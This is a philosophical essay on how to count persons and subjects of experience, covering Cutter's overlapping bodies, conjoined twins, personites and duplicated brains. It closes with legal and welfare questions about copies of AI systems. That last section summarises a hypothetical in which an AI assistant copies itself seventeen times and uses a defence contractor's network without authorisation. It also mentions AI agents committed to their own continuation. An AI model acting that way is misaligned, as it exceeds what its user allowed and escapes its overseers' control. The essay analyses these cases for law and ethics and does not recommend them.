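At the edge of your body there are always atoms that are neither clearly part of you nor clearly separate, in a flake of skin, for example, or a breath you are about to let out. For each of these atoms, there are body-shaped collections that include it and others that leave it out. With only 20 such atoms, there are 2²⁰ collections, which is more than a million. Readers who think that they are brains can repeat the exercise at the edge of the brain. Cutter then argues as follows:

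1. There is exactly one conscious being in your chair.
2. If physicalism is true, at least one of these collections is conscious.
3. If physicalism is true and one of them is conscious, many of them are.
4. So physicalism is false.

The third step assumes that a huge difference cannot consist in a tiny one. Two of the collections might differ by a single atom, whereas being in agony and feeling nothing are as different as two conditions can be. Cutter accepts that a tiny difference can cause a huge one, as when one more straw breaks a camel's back, but a healthy camel and a paralysed camel can't differ only in one microscopic detail.

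One of several physicalist replies, from Sider, compares being conscious to being a house. All of a house except one window could be a house if it stood alone, but it is not a second house, because it is part of a bigger one. Likewise, a collection of atoms might fail to be conscious just because it is part of a slightly larger conscious thing. Cutter accepts this about houses, since nothing is better or worse off for being a house. But he thinks it is "cold comfort" that the word "agony" does not apply to a collection that is internally exactly like someone in agony.

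Another reply is that exactly one collection is conscious but it is vague which one. If vagueness means there is no fact of the matter, then for each collection it is indeterminate whether it has rich experience or none. Cutter might accept a little indeterminacy about whether a snail has faint experience, though he doubts even this. But he thinks it could not be indeterminate whether something is in agony or feels nothing. On the epistemic theory of vagueness, one collection is definitely the conscious one. But then a tiny change in how people speak would have given "conscious" a different meaning, and the word would have picked out a property that no actual thinker has. Cutter finds this incredible too.

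A physicalist could also accept that there are many subjects but say that they share one pain, and that morality concerns the number of pains. Cutter objects that if one person is in pain, it would be worse to make a second person feel that very same pain. He adds that there would be many pains too, because if a pain is a physical event in the brain, the same event minus the movement of one particle is also a pain.

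Cutter's solution is that a cloud of overlapping bodies jointly produces the experiences of one immaterial subject. None of the bodies is conscious, and it is not a problem that any one of them would have been enough to produce the experiences. He thinks a dualist who rejects souls could instead suppose that, by a law of nature, one randomly selected body in each cloud has experiences.

Both solutions give the right number of subjects, but only because Cutter chose laws that do. He admits that other laws would produce too many, and says it is reasonable to suppose that ours do not. A dualist also needs a law for the case in which someone slowly joins two brains. That law would have to specify when two immaterial subjects become one, or when one of them stops having experiences.

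As with Merricks's overlapping thinkers, a Bundle Theorist can question whether the extra subjects add anything that matters. A farmer who owns a field also owns the field minus one square metre at its northern edge, the field minus one square metre at its southern edge, and millions of other overlapping plots, but she owns no more land than a neighbour whose field is the same size. Similarly, a million brain events that share nearly all their parts need not contain more pain than one of them does. Cutter's example of a second sufferer is convincing when we picture someone in another chair, but much less so when the second sufferer is the first one minus an atom.

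If we accept this reply, we cannot measure harm by counting everything that truly qualifies as feeling it. The reply will also not satisfy anyone who is as sure as Cutter that there is literally one conscious thing in the chair. A simple self is an attractive answer for that person because it has no edges and no parts to leave out.

### Thinking animals and conjoined twins

Animalists object, as they did to Parfit, that if you are distinct from the human animal in your chair, every thought of yours has two thinkers. Campbell and McMahan (2016), in *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning*, credit Eric Olson with a further difficulty. If you think "I am a person and not an animal", the animal thinks so too and is wrong. You would have the same evidence whichever of the two you were.

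Animalists avoid the problem by saying that you are the animal. But the Hensel twins pose the opposite problem, because there seem to be too few animals. Each twin has her own thoughts and character, feels sensations only on her own side and controls the limbs on that side. Between them they have two hearts, two stomachs, three lungs and one liver. If there is only one organism, the twins cannot both be identical to it, because they would then be identical to each other. It would be arbitrary to say that only one is.

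Animalists can say that there is one organism and therefore one person with a divided mind, that there are two overlapping organisms and therefore two persons, or that this is a borderline case of a single organism. It is very hard to believe that Abigail and Brittany are not two people. It is easier to believe that there are two organisms, but Campbell and McMahan point out that the shared organs work together as a unit, and that there could be twins who shared nearly everything below the neck.

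Campbell and McMahan conclude, much as Parfit did in 2012, that each of us is only the thinking part of an organism. For simplicity, they identify that part with the areas of the brain that make consciousness possible. The problem then returns on a smaller scale, because those areas could remain as dead tissue after you ceased to exist. The tissue therefore seems to be a second thing in the same place as you, and one may ask why it doesn't think too.

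They reply that only one thing is there at any time. While you are alive, there is a functioning brain. When it permanently loses the capacity for consciousness, the same matter then makes up a new object, a dead brain. This leaves only one thinker, but it means a pathologist who removes a brain is holding something that did not exist while the patient was conscious. A Bundle Theorist can avoid this strange result by saying, as with the farmer's plots, that a person and her brain tissue are not two thinkers in any sense that adds to the amount of thinking.

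### People who last a year

Lewis's account of persons as collections of stages also implies that there are many things that resemble persons but don't meet his definition. The collection of your stages from birth to your eighth birthday, for example, is not a person because one could add later stages to it. But while it lasts, it has a body, thoughts and feelings exactly like yours. It is one of the personites that Johnston rejects because they would have the same moral status as persons.

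In *The personite problem remains*, Noonan (2025) retells Johnston's example of a traveller who spends dreary months learning Hungarian before a holiday in Hungary. Normally nobody would object, because the person who suffers the boredom also enjoys the trip. But one personite endures all the months of study and ceases to exist before the trip begins. Punishment raises a similar problem. When a prisoner serves a sentence for an old crime, some of the personites in the cell began to exist after the crime and did not commit it.

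Ordinary morality assumes that each actual life contains only one being that matters morally, a principle that *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* calls ethical singularity. Eklund reports Johnston's conclusion that giving up this principle would have "surprising, repellent, and perhaps even disastrous" consequences. Johnston therefore also rejects the view that persons are made up of stages.

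Noonan also discusses a reply by Montminy and Russo, who argue that the personite has the traveller's thoughts while it exists. It therefore wants the traveller to enjoy Hungary, and later events fulfil that wish. Noonan doubts that this works for everyone. A seven-year-old whose parents make her do homework may have no wishes about her career, and a dog on a strict diet has no plans for a healthy old age. Their short-lived counterparts put up with the homework and the hunger without getting anything they ever wanted.

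Parfit's account of survival suggests a reply that is better because it does not depend on wishes. The personite that ends on the child's eighth birthday shares its last stage with her, and that stage is R-related to the woman she becomes. The personite is therefore related to the woman much as a patient is related to Lefty after a division. If Parfit is right that the patient has what matters in survival even though he is not Lefty, the personite has it too. Someone who accepts the argument from division therefore has little reason to pity personites.

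But this solution changes ordinary morality a little. Connectedness weakens over the years, so a benefit at 40 may compensate a child less fully than a benefit at eight. Parfit accepted a similar conclusion about prudence. If someone cares less about his distant future because few of his present hopes and loves will survive into it, Parfit thought this could not be irrational.

### Counting people or weighing experience

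If each overlapping body counted separately, we would have to change how we treat people. Cutter imagines choosing between relieving a large person's pain and relieving a small person's equally intense pain. The larger body has more atoms at its edges and therefore contains vastly more overlapping bodies, so helping the large person would relieve far more sufferers. Nobody believes this is a reason to help the large person first.

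Even multiplying everyone by the same number would affect which acts are permissible. Many people think it is wrong to break a promise for a slightly better result but permissible if enough is at stake. If every sufferer were really two subjects, enough would be at stake in more cases. Cutter treats such results as reasons to deny that there are so many subjects, but they are equally good reasons to deny that harm depends on the number of subjects.

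Additional subjects would be harder to dismiss if their experiences were really different. Crummett (2022), in *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, argues that ordinary adults may contain "non-agential subjects", which have morally significant experiences but are not responsible for some or all of what the human organism voluntarily does. If a convicted burglar contained one, sending him to prison could make that subject suffer for a burglary in which it had played no part. Unlike the burglar minus an atom, this subject would have experiences of its own, so its suffering would add to the total.

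Exact duplicates are a harder case, because they have separate brains but exactly similar experiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences, not one, and that the quantity of experience can be fractional in cases between one brain and two. On this view, curing a headache in both brains does twice as much good as curing it in one. Someone who counts only one experience must say that once one brain has the headache, giving it to the other makes nothing worse.

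A forum post, *How many people am I?*, describes a case in which the number of people is less clear. Suppose we assign half of every cell and half of every connection in a brain to one network, and the other halves to another. Each network contains the whole pattern of the person's thoughts, though the brain is still intact. If both networks are people, there may be thousands of people in one head, and a bigger brain may contain more. The post asks whether vegetarians should then care more about each cow than about each chicken.

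The post leans towards counting one person, because the networks are not causally independent. A change in one of two separate duplicates would lead them to think and act differently from each other, whereas normal brain activity would quickly remove a difference between the two interwoven networks. This is a sensible way to count agents, but it does not settle how much experience there is. Two perfectly synchronised duplicates in separate rooms might never differ either, and it would be odd if their pains counted separately only because they could have differed.

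A Bundle Theorist therefore has reason to separate the question of how many people there are from the question of how much suffering there is. The number of people affects who can make a promise, commit a crime or own a house, while the amount of suffering may depend on the amount of experience, however we divide it among subjects. An Ego Theorist may resist this separation because she thinks that suffering is bad for someone, and that it matters whether one soul or two bears it.

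### Counting copies of AI systems

Software makes these questions practical, because anyone who can run a program can usually run another copy. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with several agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and the homeowner cannot say which was responsible. The assistant and its copies might be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

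Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs. Thin identity connects each action with a responsible human being. Thick identity sorts AI agents into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. They argue that the law needs thick identity because a fine deters an agent only if it makes the agent's own goals harder to achieve, so the law needs a way to tell where one set of goals ends and another begins. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

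Under one proposal, the law would create a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold money and computing power, and only agents with its digital certificate could act for it. The agents in charge would have a strong reason to share control only with others that shared their goals, and companies whose agents chose badly would tend to lose their resources. If this worked, courts would not have to discover how many agents there were, because the agents would have sorted themselves into units that a court could count.

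This resembles Parfit's club, whose rules can determine whether a later club is the same one. A court may be able to use the proposal to decide whom to fine, but counting by goals does not show how many persons there are or how many beings the fine could hurt. Two people who devote their lives to the same cause are still two people, and either can be in pain while the other is not.

In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) consider whose welfare is at stake. They define an agent's functional self as the system of memories, goals and beliefs about itself that the agent treats as its own and that guide its actions. Two agents have the same functional self to the extent that these contents are similar and play the same roles, however the agents acquired them. This account departs from Parfit's, since an agent built from scratch could be the same self as an existing agent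 without any causal link to it.

On this account, two running copies are separate candidates for moral concern, but they do not have separate interests. Yoshizawa and Kanai assume that an agent's welfare depends on its goals and commitments. If a thousand copies have the same goals, they have the same interests, and deleting one need not frustrate those interests while others keep running. As the copies have different experiences and form different plans, their interests diverge, and deleting one may become more harmful. A company therefore could not make its product a thousand times more morally important just by running it on a thousand machines.

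Yoshizawa and Kanai acknowledge that this does not follow if welfare depends on experience. A thousand copies that could feel pain might have a thousand pains, as Bostrom's view of duplicated brains implies. Goals also differ in whether one success satisfies every copy. If all the copies want someone to prove a certain theorem, a single proof is enough. But if each copy wants itself to keep running, keeping one copy satisfies only that copy's wish, even though they would all express the wish in the same words. Yoshizawa and Kanai allow that an agent might be committed to its own particular continuation, and for such agents the number of interests would grow with the number of copies.
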